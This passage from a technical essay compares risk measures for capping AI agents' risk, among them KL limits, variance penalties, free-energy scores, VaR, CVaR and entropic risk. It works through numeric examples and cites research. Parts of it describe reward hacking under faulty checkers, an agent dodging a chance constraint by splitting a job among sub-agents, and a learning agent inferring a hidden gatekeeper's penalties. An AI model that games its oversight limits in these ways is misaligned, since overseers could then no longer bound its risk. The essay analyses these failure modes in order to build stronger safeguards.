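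A monotone measure of the recorded loss is therefore not enough. But a divergence can't replace it, because a change for the better and a change for the worse can have the same divergence. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general result of this kind for language models rewarded whenever an automated checker accepts their response. Some accepted responses are wrong. Suppose a developer tries to make these rarer using only the training record, which contains the prompts, the responses, the checker's verdicts and the model's parameters. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" among the accepted responses would leave the record unchanged, so an update that makes wrong responses rarer under one labelling makes right responses rarer under the other.

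No method based on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking fewer right ones. Moya and colleagues extend this conclusion to regularisation, because it uses only the policy and the checker. Audits that reveal whether some accepted responses are correct remove the ambiguity. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

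The KL divergence can also mislead as a measure of exposure to hidden errors. Suppose every action has a hidden loss of zero or more, averaging h per run under the base policy. Always taking A makes A 1/0.6 times as likely, so the average hidden loss is at most 1.67h. The policy that takes C more often could have an average hidden loss of up to 100h, if all the hidden loss comes from C. Yet the KL divergence is higher for the policy that always takes A.

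Staying close to the base policy also has a drawback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if the base policy is poor, a strong penalty for departing from it keeps the trained policy poor, while a weak one lets the trained policy exploit errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of language models has succeeded without a KL penalty.

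A designer who distrusts the recorded loss can instead add a margin to the loss of each action, with larger margins where there is less evidence. A monotone risk measure of the total then penalises D heavily and hardly penalises A, which the agent has taken in 60% of its past runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) develop a similar penalty in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They define risk as the chance that training produces a policy worse than the reference policy. In an idealised model with normally distributed reward errors, they show that the best penalty near the reference policy weights each departure from that policy by the covariance of the errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also treats the true reward as uncertain, and optimises the policy for a range of possible rewards.

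Such methods require some idea of where the errors are. A KL limit requires only the two policies' action probabilities, so a developer can use it even against errors that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to keep the KL limit as a separate limit alongside a monotone risk measure, but not to treat the KL divergence as the risk.

### Standard deviation and variance

Engineers also measure risk as the expected loss plus a multiple β of the standard deviation. This score is translation invariant, positively homogeneous and subadditive, so monotonicity is the only condition for coherence that it fails. For example, one policy never gains or loses anything, and a second gains 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The second policy is at least as good in every state. Its expected loss is −1 and its standard deviation is 9.95, so with β = 1 it scores 8.95 and is rated riskier than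 the first policy, which scores 0. The worst-case formula would have to give the gain a probability of −8.95% to produce this score.

A smaller β doesn't solve the problem. A gain with probability p, and no loss otherwise, has a positive score whenever β is above √(p/(1 − p)). With β = 0.1, the score is slightly negative for a 1% chance of a gain but positive for a 0.1% chance.

*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) gives the exact condition for a score of this type to be monotone. The deviation times its multiplier must never exceed the gap between the expected loss and the worst possible loss. This is necessary because no policy should score as riskier than a guarantee of its own worst loss. In the example, the gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95. As the gain becomes rarer, the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap grows without limit, so no positive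 multiple of the standard deviation satisfies the condition for all losses.

Replacing the standard deviation with the variance causes a similar failure, but this one depends on the size of the gain instead of its rarity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean cost plus variance is higher, at 3.75 against 3.4375. In general, when the score is the mean plus β times the variance, slightly lowering the loss in a state raises the score if that loss is already more than 1/(2β) below the mean, because the variance term then grows faster than the mean falls.

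This flaw affects the behaviour of systems that plan ahead. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) studies systems that collect non-negative rewards until they reach a goal, and maximise the expected total minus a multiple of its variance. Once the system has collected more than a certain amount, the optimal policy switches to minimising its expected further reward. A delivery robot with this objective, rewarded for each delivery, would start avoiding deliveries once it had made unusually many.

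Swiss regulators have also made the mistake of using a risk measure that violates monotonicity. The measure is part of the Swiss Solvency Test, which determines how much capital insurers in Switzerland must hold. *A Note on the Swiss Solvency Test Risk Measure* gives a simple example of the violation and derives a replacement, the largest coherent risk measure that never exceeds the original.

Variance penalties are still popular. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that manufacturers prefer them because they have a single risk parameter and match the engineering idea of process variability. This preference makes sense when any departure from a target is a defect, as when a machine part can be too long or too short. But the designer can then define the loss as the distance from the target and apply a monotone measure to it. Variance penalties also can't violate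 monotonicity if all losses are normally distributed, because one normal loss can be at least as low as another in every state only if both have the same variance. However, the losses of an agent with a small chance of a catastrophe are far from normally distributed.

### A variance penalty across several rewards

Developers often score a language model's response on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and format, and then average the scores. A response can then make up for a safety failure by being very correct. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, replace the average with

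A = −(1/k) ln( (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−kZⱼ) ).

M is the number of criteria, and Zⱼ is the response's reward on criterion j, standardised against other responses to the same prompt. The number k is positive, and a larger k gives the lowest rewards more weight. A approaches the average reward as k goes to zero and the minimum reward as k goes to infinity. With k = 1, a response with rewards of 2 and −2 scores −1.33, while one with two rewards of 0 scores 0, although both have an average reward of 0.

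The formula is monotone, although the paper's full title describes the method as variance regularisation. −A is the entropic risk measure of the losses −Zⱼ, with θ = k and a probability of 1/M for each criterion. A increases with Zⱼ at a rate of exp(−kZⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all criteria, which is always positive. Standardising the rewards preserves monotonicity, because raising one response's raw reward, with the other responses' rewards fixed, never lowers its standardised reward.

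When the rewards differ little, A is only approximately their mean minus k/2 times their variance. Montero and colleagues also test an explicit version, the mean minus β times the variance, which is not monotone. With β = 1, raising one of two rewards from 1 to 2 while the other stays at 0 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0. In general, raising a reward lowers the explicit score once that reward is more than 1/(2β) above the response's average, or 0.5 above it when β = 1. When the researchers trained on plain averages, the standard deviation across criteria was about 0.6, so rewards above this threshold are probably common.

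In their main experiment, they trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 language models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each. They then tested the models on the 5,000 questions in the HealthBench benchmark. The figures below are means over five training runs, given first for each run's best checkpoint and then for the end of training.

| Model size | Plain average (GDPO) | RVPO | Explicit variance penalty |
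|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.172, 0.023 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.215, 0.160 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.254, 0.217 | 0.222, 0.153 |

RVPO did better than the plain average throughout, especially at the end of training. The explicit penalty matched RVPO at 7 billion parameters, the size at which the researchers tuned both methods, but collapsed at 3 billion. Monotonicity doesn't explain RVPO's results, because the plain average and the minimum are also monotone, and the minimum ended at only 0.041 for the 7-billion model. In a second experiment, on calling software tools, RVPO learned the required format faster, but all the methods reached similar final accuracy.

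RVPO also addresses a different kind of risk from the other measures in this section. It penalizes variance across the criteria for one response rather than across runs, so it adds no special penalty for a policy that gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 attempts. It also depends on accurate rewards. When random noise replaced the labels of one weak criterion, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight and the minimum gave it 2.10 times, although HealthBench scores did not measurably fall in either case. RVPO still pairs its monotone score with a KL penalty against a reference policy, which separately guards against errors.

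### Monotone alternatives

A designer who wants to penalise spread can count only the losses above the average by using the semideviation, which is the square root of E[max(0, L − E[L])²]. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) uses the expected loss plus α times the semideviation, a risk measure that is coherent for α between 0 and 1. The paper shows how to estimate the measure's gradient from sampled runs so that a system can learn to reduce the risk.

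Leaving out the square root gives the semivariance, which *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes as widely used in portfolio management because it fits investors' intuitive idea of risk. But the expected loss plus a multiple of the semivariance is not monotone. A larger gain in a good run lowers the average loss, which leaves ordinary runs further above the average. Because the semivariance squares these distances, the penalty can grow by more than the average loss falls. Baier, Piribauer and Starke prove in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) that for any penalty weight there are problems in which the optimal policy ends up minimising its further reward.

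They find that the mean absolute deviation, E|L − E[L]|, avoids this behaviour if its multiplier is at most 1/2, but can fail to with any larger multiplier. The optimal policy may then have to randomise, and finding it can require solving an exponentially large optimisation problem. A penalty on results worse than a fixed threshold is simpler and also avoids this behaviour, and an optimal policy need not randomise. But this score is not translation invariant, because the threshold stays fixed when the same constant is added to every loss.

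The next table lists these scores for a 1% chance of a gain and no chance of a loss. Doing nothing scores 0, so a positive score violates monotonicity.

| Expected loss plus | Gain of 100 | Gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8.95 | 89.5 |
| Variance | 98 | 9,890 |
| Semivariance | −0.01 | 89 |
| Semideviation | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| Half the mean absolute deviation | −0.01 | −0.1 |
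| Variance, with the monotone correction | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

The correction in the last row comes from *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004). It keeps the mean-variance score wherever that score is monotone and changes it as little as possible elsewhere. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) explains it as the best mean-variance score an investor could get by giving away part of the gains. Here the best choice is to keep a gain of only about 0.5, whether the full gain is 100 or 1,000. The corrected score is a convex risk measure whose penalty on an alternative model Q is (E_P[(Q/P)²] − 1)/(4β). *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same correction in a training objective.

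Maccheroni and colleagues compare the mean-variance score with the corrected score for an investor who can borrow to buy a risky asset. When the asset returns 1.05 times the investment in the best of five states, both scores lead her to invest 2.08 times her wealth. If the return in that state rises to 3 times the investment and nothing else changes, the mean-variance score leads her to cut her holding to 0.06 times her wealth, while the corrected score leads her to cut it only to 1.84 times.

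The corrected score ignores increases in gains already above the cut-off, so *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proposes a version that always improves when the outcome does. The monotonicity axiom does not require this, since it only forbids a better outcome from raising the risk. Ignoring these increases does little harm when the score is used to cap risk, because the system still earns more expected reward from a larger gain. If the score is the system's whole objective, however, a larger gain above the cut-off does not improve that objective.

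## Free-energy scores as measures of risk

The divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones is a more plausible measure of risk than the divergence from a base policy, because only the former depends on how bad each outcome is. This measure comes from active inference, the theory of perception and action that builds on the free-energy principle. *Normative active inference* (2025) applies the theory to AI governance and defines risk as this divergence. Other free-energy scores differ in how they treat information, which largely determines whether they are monotone.

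### Two ways to score the future

The original quantity, variational free energy, concerns perception. An agent receives an observation o, such as a blurred camera image, and has to infer the hidden state x that caused it. Its model assigns a joint probability p(o, x), but exact inference often takes too much computation, so the agent uses an approximate distribution q(x). The variational free energy is E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)], which equals the surprise, −ln p(o), plus the KL divergence of q(x) from the exact answer p(x | o). Free energy therefore never falls below the surprise, and lowering it improves the approximation.

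Planning requires a score for observations that have not happened yet. Let Q stand for the model's predictions under a policy π, and let p̃(o, x) be a joint distribution that favours desired outcomes. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, compare two candidates, the expected free energy (EFE), which is standard in active inference, and the free energy of the future (FEF):

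EFE = E_Q[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

FEF = E_Q[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

Subtracting the EFE from the FEF leaves E_Q[ln Q(x | o) − ln Q(x | π)]. This is the expected information gain, I, which is never negative and measures how far the observation is likely to move the agent's beliefs about the state. Lower scores are better, so the EFE favours informative policies more than the FEF does.

The sign of I depends on how one factorises p̃(o, x), though papers often describe the difference between the EFE and the FEF as a change of sign. With p̃(o)Q(x | o), the EFE is E[−ln p̃(o)] − I and the FEF is E[−ln p̃(o)]. With p̃(o | x)Q(x | π), the EFE is E[−ln p̃(o | x)] and the FEF is E[−ln p̃(o | x)] + I. Millidge and colleagues use the first form for the EFE and the second for the FEF, so I has a minus sign in one and a plus sign in the other, but the preference terms also differ. A designer who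 keeps the same preference term and only flips the sign gets two scores that are 2I apart.

The FEF is never below the expected surprise E[−ln p̃(o)], so capping the FEF at k also caps the expected surprise at k. When inference is accurate, the EFE is below the expected surprise by I, so capping the EFE at k allows an expected surprise of up to k + I. This limit is looser for more informative policies.

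Millidge and colleagues conclude that seeking information does not follow from minimising free energy in the future, and that the EFE contains the information term by construction. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) derive the EFE from variational free energy, but only by adding factors to the model, which they call epistemic priors. One of these favours plans that lead to states that are hard to predict (those with high entropy). In simulated mazes, the epistemic priors made agents look for useful cues. This is a good reason to include them in an agent that must explore, but a regulator measuring harm can leave them out.

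The formulas are simpler if the agent observes the state directly. The information gain is then the entropy H of the predicted outcomes. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) gives the EFE in this case as the expected surprise minus H, a difference equal to the KL divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. The FEF is the expected surprise alone.

### Cumulative Risk Exposure

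Walters and colleagues propose a measure called Cumulative Risk Exposure. A gatekeeper program that holds the stakeholders' preference prior calculates it by simulating the agent's policy, giving each future step one of these free-energy scores, and adding up the scores, usually with a discount for later steps. The agent can't see the prior, which should make it harder for the agent to exploit mistakes in it.

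The preference prior is typically proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β sets how quickly desirability falls as the loss rises. The score for one step is then

βE[L] ± H + ln Z,

where H is the entropy term and Z is the constant that makes the preference probabilities add up to 1. The minus sign follows the EFE and encourages exploration. Walters and colleagues suggest it for research, corporate strategy and entertainment. They suggest the plus sign, which follows the FEF, for safety-critical systems, because it favours predictable futures.

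To set β, stakeholders state how desirable the lowest and highest losses are. If they consider a loss of 0 about 22,000 times as desirable as a loss of 10, then β is ln(22,000)/10, or about 1.

Walters and colleagues simulated 24 vehicles driving on a motorway. Twelve were background traffic and 12 were test vehicles, of which either 4 or all 12 had gatekeepers. The loss combined departure from a target speed, collisions, and driving too close to other vehicles, especially when their speeds differed. Each test vehicle could drive in a "Hotshot" style, with tailgating and aggressive lane changes, or in a "Defensive" style.

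Every 5 steps, each gatekeeper sampled 128 possible 10-step futures, calculated a risk score, and averaged it with the scores of nearby vehicles. It switched its vehicle to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when the average fell below 1.8. The researchers ran 1,200 simulated worlds of up to 80 steps for each arrangement and for two baselines in which all the test vehicles drove in a single style throughout.

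With 12 gatekeepers, the vehicles crashed about as rarely as in the Defensive baseline during the first half of the run, but more often after that. In the first half they earned nearly as much for speed as in the Hotshot baseline, and around step 25 their average loss was well below either baseline's. With 4 gatekeepers, the vehicles crashed slightly less than in the Hotshot baseline. For most of the run, only 10% to 40% of the test vehicles were driving defensively, so the gatekeepers made driving safer without slowing every vehicle down.

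However, the score in this experiment had no entropy term. Walters and colleagues dropped it because the simulation was fully observable and they assumed that the loss and the preference prior were correct. This left the discounted expected loss, Σ γᵗE[Lₜ], where γ is the discount factor. An agent that sees every car around it can still be unsure what they will do next, so full observation alone does not make the entropy zero. The experiment is therefore evidence for switching policies based on simulated expected loss, which does not require the free-energy principle.

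The experiment also did not test whether hiding the preference prior helps, because the vehicles followed fixed driving rules and did not learn. An agent that learns could infer what the gatekeeper penalises from its interventions.

### Testing the axioms on three outcomes

Suppose a policy can lead to a loss of 0, 1 or 10, and the preference prior is proportional to exp(−loss), so β = 1. The preferred probabilities are 0.731 for a loss of 0, 0.269 for a loss of 1 and 0.00003 for a loss of 10, and ln Z is 0.313. The table gives the scores of five policies with the entropy subtracted, left out or added. Subtracting it gives the KL divergence from the preference prior.

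| Policy | Expected loss | Entropy subtracted | No entropy | Entropy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Same probabilities as the prior | 0.269 | 0 | 0.583 | 1.165 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.813 | 1.506 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 10 in a tenth of runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.988 | 1.313 | 1.638 |

With the entropy subtracted, a policy that never causes any loss scores 0.313, while one that copies the preference prior scores 0 and so counts as safer. The first policy is at least as good in every state, so the score violates monotonicity. This happens because stakeholders use the prior to say that a loss of 1 is less desirable than a loss of 0, but the divergence penalises any departure from the prior, including causing a loss of 1 less often than the prior's 26.9%.

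Adding the entropy causes the opposite mistake. A policy that always loses 1 scores 1.313, while one that loses 1 only half the time scores 1.506. The second policy scores as riskier because it is less predictable, even though it never does worse than the first. Walters and colleagues suggest this version for safety-critical systems, but a gatekeeper using it could choose a policy that is certain to cause damage over one that might avoid it.

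The score without entropy ranks the first four policies correctly. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) notes that removing the value of information from the EFE leaves expected utility. Subtracting ln Z from the score and dividing by β gives the expected loss, which is a coherent risk measure.

Keeping ln Z would violate translation invariance. If every loss rises by 5, the losses become 5, 6 and 15, but the preference probabilities stay the same because the common factor exp(−5) cancels. The scores in the table would therefore not change, although every policy's loss would be 5 higher. A cap on such a score limits only how bad a policy is compared with the other possible outcomes.

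The versions that include entropy also depend on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two harmless routes, and the designer lists them as separate outcomes, each with a loss of 0. With the entropy subtracted, always taking the first route scores 0.862, while choosing between the routes by a coin toss scores 0.169. Both policies are certain to have a loss of 0, so the score is not law-invariant as a measure of loss. Under a cap of 0.5, the robot could not always take the same harmless route.

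These errors have a limit. If one policy scores no higher than another with the entropy subtracted, its expected loss can exceed the other's by at most (ln n)/β, where n is the number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes, the limit is 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 10. A designer who wants to keep the entropy term can therefore make it almost harmless by choosing a large β, but the term then has very little effect.

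### A preference prior that gets steeper

Without entropy, the last two policies in the table have the same score, although one of them sometimes causes a loss of 10. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) calls this kind of criterion risk-neutral because it ignores the spread and tail of the losses. Raising β does not separate the two policies, since it multiplies every expected loss by the same number. To separate them, the preference prior has to get steeper as the loss grows.

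A preference prior proportional to exp(−L²) gives a score of E[L²], up to an additive constant. A policy that always loses 1 then scores 1, while a policy that loses 10 in a tenth of runs and nothing otherwise scores 10. A preference prior proportional to exp(−exp(θL)) gives a score of E[exp(θL)], which ranks policies in the same order as the entropic risk measure. With θ = 0.5, the entropic risks of the two policies are 1 and 5.5. Both scores are monotone for losses of zero or more, provided the designer leaves out the entropy term.

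Stakeholders may find it hard to specify such a preference prior. With θ = 0.5, a loss of 10 has to be about 10⁶⁴ times less desirable than a loss of 0, and few people could give a meaningful answer on that scale. Asking only about the lowest and highest losses doesn't reveal the shape of the curve, because a straight line and a steep curve can both pass through the same two points. A designer would need to ask about losses in between, or ask people to choose between gambles.

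Some researchers argue that expected free energy is already risk-averse. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, recommend it for work such as robot-assisted surgery, where mistakes can be catastrophic. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent has two moves and doesn't know which arm is which, but a cue in the bottom arm reveals this. According to their analysis, an active inference agent checks the cue first and then earns a guaranteed $1,000. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between checking the cue and guessing an arm.

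The divergence from preferred outcomes does not explain this choice, because it is the same whether the agent fetches the cue or guesses on the first move. Both moves have an expected log-preference of 0, since the possible gain and loss from guessing cancel. They also have the same entropy, since the agent is equally unsure of the layout. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that changing the loss from −1,000 to −1,001 would lead a reward-maximising agent to fetch the cue, but object that the exact number is arbitrary. But a designer who writes a preference prior has to choose similar numbers.

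Kuhn gives an example in which expected free energy lacks risk aversion. A paraglider can climb a 1 km mountain with a 0.6 probability of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 0.4 probability of success. A failed climb ends in a chasm and has a reward of 0. If the reward for success is the mountain's height in kilometres, both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and the same entropy, so their expected free energies are equal. A person with diminishing returns to height would choose the safer climb. An active inference agent would do the same if its preference prior included those diminishing returns, but Kuhn doubts that such personal utility functions fit the theory's physical foundations.

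### Credit for information and ignorance

Expected free energy can also make a policy with a higher loss look safer because it yields more information. Suppose a warehouse robot doesn't know whether a shelf is sturdy or weak, and each is equally likely. It can drive around the shelf, which causes no loss and reveals nothing, or bump it, which causes a loss of 0.5 and reveals whether the shelf is sturdy. The information gain from bumping it is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 1 and the common constant left out, driving around scores 0 and bumping the shelf scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. Bumping the shelf scores lower for any β below 1.39.

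With the sign reversed, the score would penalize the robot for learning. Reading a free sensor that prevented an average loss of 0.5 would still raise the robot's score by 0.193. A safety measure should not discourage a robot from checking its sensors.

Information about the shelf may prevent damage later, but if the simulation runs far enough ahead, the expected loss already includes this benefit, and a separate reward for information counts it twice. Kuhn makes this point about a version of the maze where the agent can't leave an arm once it enters. Guessing has an expected reward of 0, while fetching the cue first guarantees a reward of 1, so an agent that looks two moves ahead fetches the cue without any bonus for information.

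The bonus is more useful when a planner can't represent such reactions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that standard expected free energy evaluates fixed sequences of actions and does not represent how later actions would depend on new observations. In a fixed sequence, learning that a shelf is weak can't change what the robot does next, so the predicted loss leaves out the benefit of knowing. If a gatekeeper simulates the whole policy, including its reactions, the predicted loss includes that benefit.

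The entropy term also lowers the risk scores of policies whose outcomes the agent is uncertain about. In a simulation in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), agents learned to cross a 3 by 3 grid of tiles from the top left corner to the bottom right. Of the 256 four-move sequences, 6 reached the goal. Agents whose only preference at every step was for the goal tile eventually gave some failing sequences lower risk scores than successful ones. The agents had rarely tried these failing sequences, so their beliefs about where the moves would lead were spread over many tiles.

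Suppose the preference prior gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar successful route spends three steps on other tiles, at a divergence of 4.61 each, and one on the goal, at 0.08, for a total of 13.9. An unfamiliar route that could be on any of the nine tiles at each of its four steps has a total divergence of only 7.6. Without the entropy term, the successful route still totals 13.9 but the unfamiliar one totals 16.4, so the successful route correctly scores lower.

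Torresan and colleagues point out that other parts of the method limited the damage. A separate free-energy term penalised uncertain sequences, and the agents chose each move by adding up the support for it across all sequences. After a sharp drop around episode 50, at least 60% of these agents still reached the goal in most episodes. Spreading the preferences over tiles near the goal reduced the error, and giving the agents a precise intermediate goal for every step removed it. Trying an unfamiliar sequence also taught the agents where it led. That is useful in a harmless grid, but a gatekeeper should not treat ignorance of what an untested policy will do as a reason to give it a better safety score.

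### The case for one quantity

Supporters of free-energy scores value them partly because they put several kinds of uncertainty on one scale. *Gaia Network* (Kaufmann and Leventov, 2023) proposes free energy as a shared unit of account for uncertainty about the model, randomness in the world, risk and realised loss. Agents could use it to compare plans and price knowledge. A gatekeeper could likewise add up the scores of neighbouring vehicles, as in the motorway experiment, and restrain one that gains speed by making the others worse off.

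Measuring information and harm in a common unit requires an exchange rate between them. That rate is 1/β, so a nat of information offsets one unit of loss when β = 1 and 0.2 units when β = 5. A designer may have good reasons to choose a particular rate for an agent that has to explore. But a regulator who caps the combined score allows the agent to offset damage with information, even if the people harmed don't benefit from what it learns.

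Supporters also argue that the method needs no detailed safety specification. Walters and colleagues contrast it with proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees, which require rigorous models of the world, and with cautious "Scientist AI" systems, which may need massive computing power. Stakeholders would only have to say which outcomes they prefer. This is an advantage when people can judge results more easily than they can write rules for every situation. But the gatekeeper still needs a model to predict those results, and if it samples 128 futures, there is an 88% chance that none of them will include an accident with a probability of one in a thousand.

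In the motorway experiment, the researchers used rules of thumb to set the preferences, which included the target speed, the collision penalty and the risk threshold. They suggest that stakeholders who want fewer collisions can raise the collision penalty, which is easy to do and explain. But under expected loss, a higher penalty scales the loss from every collision by the same factor, so one crash involving ten cars still counts the same as ten separate crashes if the recorded losses are equal.

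Walters and colleagues also say that their framework accounts for uncertainty about the preferences. How well it does depends on how the designer combines different views. Suppose two stakeholders are equally likely to be right about an outcome, and one gives it a preference probability of 0.37 while the other gives it 0.00005. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.185 and a surprise of 1.69, close to the more lenient stakeholder's 0.99. Averaging the surprises instead gives 5.45, and taking the more cautious view gives 9.90. Averaging the probabilities is the standard way to combine them, but then a severe warning from one stakeholder barely affects the score if the other sees no problem.

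## Subadditivity: several agents, copies of one model and divided tasks

A company that runs many AI agents may be unable to calculate the risk of all of them together, but it can still give each agent its own limit. Subadditivity determines whether those separate limits also bound the total. If ρ is subadditive and the agents have losses L₁, …, Lₙ and limits k₁, …, kₙ, then

ρ(L₁ + … + Lₙ) ≤ ρ(L₁) + … + ρ(Lₙ) ≤ k₁ + … + kₙ.

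A company with a total limit of 1,000 can therefore give ten teams 100 each, and no team needs to know what the others are doing.

Every coherent risk measure is subadditive because it is the highest expected loss over a set of models of the world. The risk of the agents' total loss is the expected total under the model that is worst for them together. No agent has a higher expected loss under that model than under the model that is worst for it alone, so the risk of the total can't exceed the sum of the separate risks.

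The usual argument for the axiom is diversification, since one agent may do well when another does badly. Majumdar and Pavone extend this argument from two robots to two subtasks of one robot, and add that the axiom promotes redundancy. But subadditivity only forbids the combined risk from exceeding the sum of the separate risks, so a measure can still assign the full sum to two robots that always fail together.

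### VaR and divided tasks

Suppose an agent loses 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. The table compares one such agent with two of them.

| Measure | One agent | Two independent agents | Two agents that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

One agent has a VaR of 0 because it fails in only 4% of cases, which is below the 5% cutoff. The chance that at least one of two independent agents fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100, although their separate VaRs add up to 0. For CVaR, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.16% in which both agents fail and another 4.84% in which one does. Their combined CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, which is less than the 160 that their separate CVaRs add up to.

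The last column is more worrying for a regulator because VaR is lower when the two agents always fail together than when they fail independently. If they always fail together, they lose 200 at once, but the chance of any loss is still only 4%, so VaR returns to 0.

Föllmer and Weber give the general condition for such a violation, which is that two accidents each have a probability within the limit but the probability that at least one happens is above it. They also note that VaR is convex, and hence subadditive, when the losses are jointly normal and the level is at most 50%, but this is little help with agents that usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a lot.

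VaR limits and chance constraints violate subadditivity, so an agent can get around them by dividing its task. Suppose a job has a 20% chance of destroying a database worth 100, so it fails a constraint that allows at most a 5% chance of loss. The agent creates five sub-agents and picks one at random to do the job. Each sub-agent now has only a 4% chance of causing the loss, so all five pass, but the chance of losing the database is still 20%. Dividing the job does not reduce total CVaR. Measured over the worst 5% of outcomes, the undivided job has a CVaR of 100, while the five sub-agents have 80 each, or 400 in total.

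Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proves that insurers could do the same on a much larger scale. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires enough capital to avoid ruin over a year with 99.5% probability, which is a VaR limit at 0.5%. A firm can split into legally separate entities and sign contracts that determine which entity bears the loss in each scenario. With 200 entities, each can bear the whole loss in a different 0.5% of scenarios. None of these losses then affects any entity's VaR, and the group's total capital requirement falls to what it would be if the best possible scenario were certain.

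A regulator can prevent this by also requiring a consolidated balance sheet for the whole group, but Weber doubts that regulators could enforce the requirement for every relevant entity, since some may be outside the European Economic Area. A regulator of AI agents would have a similar problem if an agent passed parts of its job to sub-agents at other companies.

### The entropic measure and simultaneous failures

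The entropic risk measure violates subadditivity for a different reason. With θ = 1, an agent that loses 10 with probability 0.01 has an entropic risk of 5.40. Two independent copies have a combined risk of exactly twice that, 10.80, because the expected exponential of their total loss is the product of their separate expected exponentials, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Two copies that always fail together have a combined risk of 15.39. A company that allowed each copy a risk of 5.40 therefore could not assume that the pair stayed within 10.80.

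The company can fix its limits by multiplying θ by the number of agents when it tests each one. Because entropic risk is convex, the risk of n agents together at θ is at most the sum of their separate risks at nθ. At θ = 2, each copy has a risk of about 7.70, and the two add up to 15.39, which is exactly their combined risk if they fail together. However, every new agent makes the test stricter for all the others.

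Dividing a task can also lower the total under the entropic measure. If two sub-agents each bear half of the loss of 10, their separate risks add up to 1.81. With ten sub-agents bearing equal shares, the total is 0.17. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (2020) points out that every measure that is not subadditive allows some reduction of this kind, which can be limited or unlimited. The reduction is limited for the entropic measure because it is always at least the expected loss. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) proves that if every measure has this property, no division can bring the total below the expected loss, which is 0.1 here. VaR can be lower than the expected loss, so it does not have this lower bound.

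CVaR and entropic risk also differ when a company runs many independent copies. *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios* (Föllmer and Knispel, 2011) shows that CVaR per copy approaches the expected loss as the number of copies n grows, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the agent that loses 10 with probability 0.01, CVaR at 5% is 2 for a single copy, 0.34 per copy for 100 copies and about 0.12 per copy for 10,000. The entropic risk per copy stays at 5.40 for any number of copies.

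Under the entropic measure, diversification does reduce risk when several parties share the losses. *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) considers n parties who pool independent risks and split the total equally. Each party's risk then equals the risk it would have alone if θ were divided by n. If two owners had one copy each, pooling would reduce each owner's risk from 5.40 to 1.81. A single company that owns both copies gets no reduction, because it bears the total loss.

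### Whether large losses deserve a surcharge

Subadditivity implies that doubling a loss can at most double its risk, since 2L is L + L, and Föllmer and Schied dropped the axiom for that reason. Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, likewise object that subadditivity tends to leave out the danger of concentrating risk. AI agents can raise the same concern, because a company that can restore one deleted database overnight may be unable to restore a thousand at once. A thousand simultaneous deletions may therefore do more than a thousand times the harm of one.

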